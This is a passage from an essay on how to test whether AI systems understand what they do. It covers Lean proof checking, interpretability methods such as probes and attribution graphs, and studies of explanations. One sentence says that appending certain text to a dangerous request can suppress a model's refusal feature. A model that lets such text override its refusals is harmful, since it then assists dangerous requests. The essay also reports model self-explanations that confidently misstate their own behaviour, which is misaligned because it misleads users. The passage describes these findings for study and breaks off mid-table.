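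Mathematicians write proofs in a mixture of prose and formulas and leave out steps that a reader can supply. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author has to supply everything. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

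Turning a written argument into Lean is therefore a demanding translation, and AI systems have become good at it. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, lists two projects from 2026 in which AI agents formalised mathematical results without gaps. One took ten days, cost about $6,300 and produced 10,445 lines of code. The other took 35 days, cost about $15,000 and produced 5,061 lines. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company formulated its results fully in Lean.

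Lean checks the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Copying the symbols into Lean can change their meaning. For example, (n − 1) + 1 = n is true for every number n in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean it is false for n = 0 if n is a natural number, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero and the left side is then 1. A system that understands both levels should notice this and choose a different type of number.

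A tester can check a formal statement by having an expert write her own version and then proving in Lean that each implies the other. This works well for definitions and open problems but is useless for theorems that already have proofs, since any two provable statements imply each other, even unrelated ones. For those theorems, the tester could check particular cases, or have a second system translate the code back into words without seeing the original wording.

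AI systems have been less successful at translating a finished proof into an account that people can follow. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a paper and a formal proof, but two of the company's mathematicians wrote the concise note for experts. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* collects complaints about such papers. Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician in France, gave up on one by Claude after two hours. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, found an argument by ChatGPT long-winded and had to ask for a new version written as a traditional paper. Gowers's experience suggests that some of the trouble comes from how the models write by default, and that a better request may remove it.

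Science also requires translation between equations, graphs and words, and the falling stone shows how to test it. The equation for the stone's speed is v = 9.8t, its graph is a straight line, and in words, the stone gains the same amount of speed every second. A tester could draw a line that starts with the same slope and then levels off, and ask what has changed. A system that understands should answer that air resistance has grown until it balances gravity, and that v = 9.8t no longer holds. The tester should also swap the axes or use unusual units, because a system may only have memorised what textbook graphs look like.

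### A proof that a computer has checked and people are still reading

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the zeta function equals zero only at points on a certain line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines of Lean.

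*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, so Claude did not translate the hypothesis itself. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the new proof was of that statement and assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. According to HeadTopics, he ran the proof through independent checking programs. He also tested whether it could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a sensible way to check that the formal version means what it should.

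Every step of the proof is correct, but nobody has yet written a complete account of the argument as a whole. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude worked out key parts of the argument. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote to his announcement that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

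Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published two shorter versions. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. The compact version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, but it is still code. Some of the reduction probably took little insight, since Alpöge had said that the original was full of garbage, and Lean can immediately check whether a proof still holds after a deletion. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a guide to the ideas with help from several AI models. Its second version had 265 pages, and Superinteressante reports that a central step still relied on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove.

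An earlier result shows how short a high-level account can be. OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that the weaker hypothesis only rules out zeros beyond a fixed boundary and doesn't put them all on the critical line. The proof was 49 pages long. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page.

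A half-page summary is enough only for a reader who already knows the field. Radziwiłł knows it unusually well, since techniques he developed with Alexander Dunn contributed to the proof. Even so, his summary shows that the 49-page paper contained an idea an expert could state briefly, but did not make that idea easy to see.

HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, thinks people might not understand a machine's proof either because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime. The quasi-Riemann proof was clearly badly explained. The Riemann proof may well have been too, given how much of it turned out to be unnecessary, but 76,000 lines is still a lot, and nobody can be sure until somebody has written an explanation of it.

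### Whether the model can give the high-level account

If Rubinstein finishes his guide, people will understand the proof better, but that won't show that Claude does. There is already a little evidence that Claude grasps more than the individual steps. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes an announcement in which Alpöge says that the proof descends from Stepanov's argument about an easier relative of the hypothesis. That argument depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function is zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Ideas from a simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which is part of the plan of the proof. But one suggestion is not an account of the whole argument, and Alpöge, who reported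 it, isn't sure of his own summary.

A stricter test would apply the condition for causal abstraction to the proof. The model divides the argument into perhaps a dozen main steps and matches each one to the code that carries it out. The tester then weakens a step, for instance by replacing an estimate with a less precise one. Using only its outline of steps, the model predicts which later steps will fail and what weaker theorem the proof will still establish, such as one that keeps the zeros out of a smaller region. Someone makes the corresponding change in the code and runs Lean. If the outline is a correct translation, the model's predictions should match what happens in the code.

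Lean can only show that the existing lines no longer prove the later step, which might still be true for another reason. A specialist would therefore have to judge whether a failure is fundamental or needs only a small repair. The test should also include code that does nothing important. If the tester asks what such a passage does in the proof, the model should answer that it has no counterpart in the outline. The tester can check this answer by deleting the passage.

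Another test is whether the outline helps a system that has not seen the proof. The tester gives the outline to a second model and asks for a proof in Lean. A third model, identical to the second, gets the same task with an outline of the same length that omits the central idea. If only the second model succeeds, the outline contains something useful for the proof. This resembles the lesson for the chemist, except that Lean checks the result.

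The Riemann proof will soon be unsuitable for either test, because later models will train on the explanations that mathematicians publish. A tester would then need a newer proof or a model whose training ended before those explanations were published. The tester also has to say whether the claim is about the model alone or about the model with Lean and a mathematician who prompts it, since Alpöge chose the approach.

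A model that fails to explain a proof briefly may not be at fault if no short explanation exists. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. It has had a computer-assisted proof for decades, but HeadTopics reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, says there is still no conceptually clear one. The quasi-Riemann proof is a fairer test, because Radziwiłł has shown that a short account exists. A tester could give the 49 pages to a model that has never seen his summary, ask for a half-page account, and have number theorists who don't know who wrote it judge whether the argument can be rebuilt from it.

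## What evidence from inside a model adds

Most of the tests so far judge a system by its answers, but researchers had to look inside the systems to explain some of those answers, including why the taxi network's routes failed and how Llama adds months. This kind of evidence is the most direct available on a model-based account, and it can still help predict how a system will do on untried cases, which matters on an ability-based account.

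### How researchers look inside

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. Most methods for studying a model involve reading or changing this list.

Probes are for reading. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents politicians. They run texts with and without politicians through the model and record the numbers at one layer. Then they train a linear probe, which calculates

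w · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers, w gives each of them a weight, w · x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. A positive result means "politician". If the probe correctly classifies texts it was not trained on, the layer contains information about politicians or about something that correlates with them. For instance, if the texts without politicians mention no people, the probe may only have learned to detect people.

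In steering, a researcher turns up a feature in a running model and watches the output. Beckmann and Queloz report that when researchers held Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. In ablation, a researcher switches off a feature, neuron or connection to see what changes. Unlike probing, both methods can show that a part of the model affects the output.

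An attribution graph traces how the features active during a single answer affect one another. These graphs are hard to draw because a model represents far more things than it has neurons, so almost every neuron responds to a mix of them. As Queloz and Beckmann explain, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the first one's computation with replacement units. Only a few of these units are active at a time, and each tends to represent one thing. Their contributions are additive, so researchers can calculate how much each active unit raises or lowers the activity of later ones. They draw the units as points and the effects as lines. The first graph has millions of lines, and they delete as many as they can while preserving most of the computation.

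### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe may succeed because the answer is obvious from the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined probes that inferred users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of a Llama-2 chat model. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but a simple program that counted short sequences of text in the conversations, with no access to the model, was right 92% to 98% of the time. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these facts, so the probes' success doesn't show whether the model worked out anything about its users.

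Garg proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is the score achievable from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 90% covers three-quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling when the floor is 60%, but only a sixth when the floor is 88%.

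Some well-known results hold up under this comparison. Researchers trained probes to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. The probes also correctly classified about 97% of statements translating Spanish into English, while a program trained only on the wording of the number statements did no better than guessing on the translations.

A model may work something out and then not use the result, so a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's answers. To test whether the information is used, researchers have to change the internal state that the probe reads and check whether the answers change accordingly, as they did with the taxi network.

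### The Othello network's record of the board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each square as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that C4 is next to B4. After training, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

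The researchers first ruled out memorization. They trained another copy of the model without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and then tested it on a set of games that included them. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

A list of moves shows who placed each disc but not what colour it is now, since a single move can flip many discs. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. More flexible, nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The trained network clearly had information about the board, but a sceptic could still doubt that it represented the board, because an expert can find jet streams in the output of a climate model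 even if nothing in the program stands for a jet stream.

The researchers edited the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Training could not have included those boards, so the network must have been working out moves from its record of the discs.

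In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that the record was simpler than it had seemed. A linear probe identified whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with up to 99.6% accuracy. Linear probes for black and white had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction stands for black. They could also flip a disc in the record just by adding a direction to the network's activity, with an average of 0.10 errors.

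Using Garg's floor leads to the same conclusion. A program that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored every flip was right about 80% of squares, while the linear probe for black and white was right about 74%. Since the moves fully determine the board, the ceiling is 100%, and the probe's share of the headroom is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −30%. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covered more than 90% of the headroom.

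However, the board representation only partly explains the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. By then most empty squares are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the moves in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods at once.

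*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and Beckmann and Queloz report that the models arrived at very similar representations of the board. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states. The moves are also enough to reconstruct the board, whereas a patient's medical notes are almost never enough to reconstruct her illness.

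### A diagnosis traced from symptoms to question

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. In one experiment, which Queloz and Beckmann describe in detail, they gave the model a medical case and asked which other symptom the doctors should ask about if they could ask about only one. The patient was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised.

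Claude's preferred answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (too much protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It fits the woman's symptoms, but the prompt never names it. In the attribution graph, the lines from the symptoms to the answer ran through features for preeclampsia. If Claude had produced the answer without any diagnosis, only because the words in the prompt often appear near "visual disturbances" in medical texts, the lines should have run straight from the symptoms to the answer. The graph also contained features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system (the gallbladder and bile ducts).

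The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia feature. Claude's first choice changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the rival disease.

This is much better evidence than the correct answer alone, because it shows that the diagnosis helped to produce the question. But it comes from one case, and Queloz and Beckmann think it supports trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of patient. It also doesn't show that Claude has learned why preeclampsia affects eyesight, since a model that had learned only a list of diseases and their signs could produce the same graph. Researchers could suppress the feature in many more cases, including some patients with unrelated illnesses, for whom Claude's questions should stay the same. They should also suppress unrelated features, to check that the change in its questions doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

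### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort such findings into three tiers. The lowest, conceptual understanding, requires a feature that brings together the many ways one thing can appear. The bridge feature qualifies because it responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages.

State-of-the-world understanding requires the connections between a model's features to match the facts. Training fixes some of these connections, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball and, it seems, the one between preeclampsia and its symptoms. Other parts of the model's representation of the world change as it runs. For example, the Othello network's record of the board changes after every move.

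The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a circuit replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. The main example is the small network that adds numbers as angles. A circuit can be very general without reaching this tier. Many models have a circuit that completes repeated sequences, so that after "Michael Jordan" has appeared in a text, the next "Michael" makes "Jordan" more likely. This circuit works even on random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

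The tiers help describe what a model contains, but they don't show whether the model used any of it to produce a particular answer, which is what a doctor needs to know. The same model may also contain memorised passages and crude shortcuts, all running in parallel.

### Sound circuitry, depth and hold

In their September 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann offer a definition that covers use as well as content. They call a set of features, connections and circuits "sound" to the extent that it matches the structure of the subject, and not by accident, so that it would give reliable answers if the model applied it properly. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if four conditions hold:

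- it contains sound circuitry for the task;
- the case activates that circuitry;
- the model applies the circuitry to the case correctly;
- the circuitry controls the output.

On long detours, the taxi network met the first two conditions but often failed the third, because it lost track of its location even though its internal map was good.

Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry gets used and determines the answer. A diagnostic model that always applies the crude rule that high blood pressure in pregnancy means preeclampsia has a shallow understanding with a firm hold. A model that accurately represents how the disease develops, but uses that representation only when the notes read like a textbook, has a deep understanding with a weak hold.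 The two models could easily get the same score, but they need different training.

This distinction is useful, but the definition is hard to test because it requires only that some sound circuitry be present, in any form. A researcher who searches for it and finds none has not refuted the claim. She could refute it by showing that a shortcut controls the model's answers. Otherwise, the claim can be tested only if the person making it says in advance which features the model should have and what suppressing them should do.

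### Good parts behind wrong answers

If all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then, provided apples exist, some apples are institutions. Both arguments are valid, but language models are less likely to accept the second. According to Queloz and Beckmann, two teams, led by Kim and Valentino, found a circuit that correctly evaluates the logical form of both arguments, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are override it. Someone who saw only the wrong answer might conclude that the model had no mechanism for following the logic.

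Rai and colleagues went further in their study of brackets, restoring the right answers by strengthening the reliable mechanisms. To show that the model already had the skill, researchers should choose what to strengthen using one set of problems and test it on another. Otherwise they might keep adjusting the model until it gave the answers they wanted.

A model can also have a working mechanism and fail to use it. Adding certain text to a dangerous request can suppress the feature that would normally make the model refuse. Or the model may have too little computation available to use the mechanism, as when it must answer without first writing out any steps.

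Queloz and Beckmann describe a study by Venhoff and colleagues (2026), who compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model, which lacked that training. The trained model's reasoning consisted of a few recurring moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and the base model already had the matching patterns of activity. When a simple program chose the next move and steered the base model towards it, most of the performance gap disappeared. The base model could evidently make the moves but was bad at choosing when to make them.

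### Shortcuts behind right answers

Eshuijs and colleagues found that GPT-2 classified film reviews reliably, but partly by using actors' names. Some of the model's attention heads (parts that carry information from one token to another) used the name to push the verdict one way before the model had finished processing the review. On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the model did not understand those reviews, regardless of its accuracy.

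A tester could find this shortcut by swapping the names, but only if she thought to try that. Tracing what drives the verdict can reveal a cue she had not suspected.

### Two mistakes about mechanisms

Internal evidence can also mislead. A sound circuit for a task may be inactive in some cases where the model still does the task. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "localisation fallacy" for concluding from this that the model doesn't understand those cases, because that conclusion assumes that understanding must be located in one place.

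Their best evidence against that assumption is *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and others, 2026). It looked for small sets of connections in GPT-2 that could do a task with all the other connections masked. After finding one set, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Twenty searches produced multiple sets with little overlap. Three connections seemed at first to form a common core, but when the researchers excluded any one of them, the search still found a set that could do the task.

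This shows that a model can have several sufficient circuits, though a circuit that works when all other connections are masked may not be one the intact model normally uses. Even so, an alarm that goes off whenever one known circuit is inactive would give false warnings if another sound circuit had taken over.

The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to conclude that a model doesn't understand because a crude rule contributed to its answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, for example, it made a rough estimate as part of a method that worked. The same inference is often good when applied to people. If a pupil adds whenever a problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less", a teacher who discovers this has reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problems.

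Anyone who says that a second circuit took over still has to find it. Similarly, a crude rule is part of a sound method only if other parts of the model correct its errors in all the cases the claim covers. Nothing in the model reliably corrected for the effect of the actors' names, since changing them often changed the verdict.

### What is possible with the largest models

An attribution graph is an approximation. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret, and those terms may contain something important. "The preeclampsia feature" is shorthand for several related features that the researchers grouped together. Chen and colleagues also warn that methods for assessing what a model represents work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable.

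Model size is a bigger obstacle. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) puts the Othello network at 25 million weights, far fewer than the billions or trillions in a large language model, and even there the board doesn't fully account for the network's internal activity. Work on larger models tends to be coarser. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* used methods such as removing whole layers to locate knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs in five models. It found that Llama3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. This finding is useful but falls far short of explaining how the model reaches a diagnosis.

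Coarse methods can still answer some questions about understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind suppressed the ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared the ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text. A tester could use this method to check whether a model's success depends mostly on recall, without tracing individual circuits.

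Queloz and Beckmann argue that studying how a model does one type of task is often enough to assess a claim about it, without taking the whole model apart. They also give reasons to expect larger models to generalise better than small ones, for example that extra capacity leaves room for circuits that handle rare tasks. Those reasons support optimism about large models as a group, but they don't establish what any one model does with a particular patient. Queloz and Beckmann note that system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, increasingly include features that researchers have found and shown to change the model's behaviour. This is welcome, but developers choose which findings to publish, and outsiders without access to the weights can't repeat the experiments. They have to rely on new cases and on changes to the wording that should or should not affect the answer.

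With access to the weights, Dr M could test the panic disorder model without reverse-engineering all of it. She might claim that the model predicts avoidance partly through a feature for places that are hard to leave. She would find the feature in one set of records and write down what should happen when she suppresses it in another. The model should become less likely to predict that patients avoid trains, lifts and cinemas, but its predictions about whether they avoid coffee should hardly change. If the predictions all fell together, or none changed, her claim about the feature would be wrong, even if the model's original predictions were as good as a therapist's.

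## When people claim to understand an AI system

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and the two can change places. When Feucht and colleagues explain how Llama adds months, the researchers are the system and Llama is the target. Their claim can fail in the same five ways as a claim about a machine:

- prediction: can they say what Llama will answer to new questions, including when it will be wrong?
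- explanation: can they say why it got "twenty months after October" wrong?
- intervention: can they change its behaviour as they intended, for example by spoiling its sums and little else?
- unification: how many kinds of question does one mechanism account for?
- translation: can they connect the weights to a procedure, and the procedure to the answers?

Feucht and colleagues don't know how Llama turns 14 into February, for example, so they could not claim to understand everything it does with months.

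People, too, can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension (knowing that something is so) from enabledness (knowing how to do something). Its example is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles. A learner might be able to make the song start at 77 without noticing that the program will eventually print "1 bottles".

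A person can also predict a model's outputs well while knowing nothing about the model. Anyone who can add will predict most of Llama's sums, because most of them are right. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, follow the philosopher Emily Sullivan in distinguishing between understanding the phenomenon and understanding how the AI system produces its outputs. The best way to tell the two apart is to look at the model's mistakes.

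### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common test in which the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, then guesses the model's answer to the altered question. In a second phase, the predictor also gets an explanation of the original answer. The difference in accuracy between the phases measures how much the explanation helped. The reasoning behind such tests, given in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

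In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. They took 50 general knowledge questions and altered each in seven ways, for instance by adding a relevant fact or changing "all birds" to "some birds". They asked participants to predict what a "robot" would answer, not to give their own opinions.

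Participants' predictions were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them. With about 700 predictions in each phase, that is roughly 14 more correct answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help users anticipate the model, but their human results support that only weakly.

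The type of alteration affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. When the altered question included an extra fact, the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When the question reversed an assumption, such as by asking about a president of France instead of a king, the explanation raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants also wrote down their reasons. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but could mislead when it merely sounded relevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can draw people away from a correct guess.

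Yes/no questions make scoring easy, but most people use language models to write longer texts, which nobody can predict word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore treats the observer's prediction as a set of possible outputs and tests whether the set contains the actual output. The set also has to be small, because a prediction as broad as "a text in English" will nearly always be right.

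Asking a model to explain itself can interfere with the test because it can make the model's answers worse, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that a model may answer differently on another run, so a tester should run each question several times before deciding how the model behaves.

### When another model does the predicting

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the predictor, which can make the results look much better. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 31 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15. But the model was a poor substitute for people, matching their predictions only about 60% of the time on the questions that both answered.

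Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. Half the test cases were ones that the classifier had got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several sets of texts, a language model that knew only the task and the possible labels scored above 70%. To do that, it had to share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

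0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

It had seen none of the classifier's answers. Presumably the same texts mislead both. Three kinds of explanation raised such scores only slightly.

One remedy is to hide the labels, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the predictor has to learn what the label means from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only associated Class_0 with "surgeon". It beat every genuine concept-based explanation, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including it as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's mistakes and using several language models as predictors. They don't claim that the predictors ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on the hard task of distinguishing emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors did less well on their own.

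*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, which is where people most need them. Two Qwen models explained their own behaviour, and five other models, from weak to very strong, tried to predict what the Qwen models would do on altered inputs. The explanations did not improve the predictions. After the Qwen models were trained further, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations included confident, specific statements that were often wrong. On this evidence, someone who has only read a model's explanations of its own behaviour has little basis for claiming to understand the model.

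### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Researchers who look inside a model can rarely check their account of how it works, because nobody knows the right one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and every wire to study the chip while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

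An engineer's account of the chip connects several levels. The chip reads an instruction, such as "add these two numbers", and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on an arithmetic unit, which consists of adders. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to this account.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest stopped some games but not others. Each of these transistors does a simple job, such as forming part of an adder, that only some of the games need, so a researcher who called one a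 "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong about what it does.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly related to it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall.

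Many of Jonas and Kording's findings were true, and some would even support successful interventions, such as removing a particular transistor to stop Donkey Kong from running. But together the findings did not explain how the chip processes information. More data would not have fixed this, because the researchers already had as much as they wanted.

The study is weaker evidence against the methods than it may seem, because Jonas and Kording applied them naively and looked only at three games starting up. They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also expected a correct hypothesis about the chip's structure to be fairly easy to test. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, now test hypotheses of this kind by copying activity between runs to check whether a network follows a proposed procedure.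 But they also use methods much like the ones that failed, including ablation, which resembles removing transistors, and probing, which resembles searching for cells that respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording's advice to try a method first on a system whose workings are known therefore applies to interpretability researchers too.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test in which a researcher uses her explanation of a network to prove that it gets at least a certain share of its answers right. If she has understood the mechanism, she can skip many cases, and the proof will be short. The test needs no predictor or answer key.

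"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small networks trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and doesn't require understanding how the network works.

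The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. For example, they attend about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Knowing the network's architecture already saves much of the work. Its output depends on a weighted average of the numbers it attends to, so success on simple inputs guarantees success on certain mixtures of them. For example, if the network is right when only 7s accompany a 50 and a final 31, and also when only 12s do, it must be right on the input 7, 12, 50, 31. This reduces the cases from 64⁴ to about 64³. The resulting proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

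Shorter proofs use the full account of how attention grows with the size of a number. They take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of those that Gross and colleagues highlight guarantees only about 70%. Each proof therefore gets two marks, its length and the ratio

b / s

where b is the accuracy it guarantees and s is the network's true accuracy. Quoting either alone would be misleading, since running every input gives a perfect ratio and a proof of nothing can be very short.

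The guarantee falls because the prover has to assume the worst about anything her explanation leaves out. This also makes the method attractive, because a bad explanation that can persuade a person will only weaken the guarantee, not make it false. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same kind tended to give better guarantees when a simplified description of attention fitted the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

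Guarantees that assume the worst case become much weaker as networks grow. In a single-layer network, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of three sets of weights that work together. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens. They also could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step, and their proofs did not reveal anything substantially new about the networks.

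A strong guarantee from a short proof is excellent evidence that someone understands a network, but a weak guarantee is much less informative. For example, the networks do find the largest number by attending to it and copying it, but the shortest proofs account for only part of their success.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Another way to check an account of a network is to see whether people can learn from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

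AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its internal activity along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with its activity along a worse one, z⁻. They then searched for a direction v, using as few components as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Such a direction may stand for something that the better plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. These two checks removed about 98% of the candidates.

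Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, but were never told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
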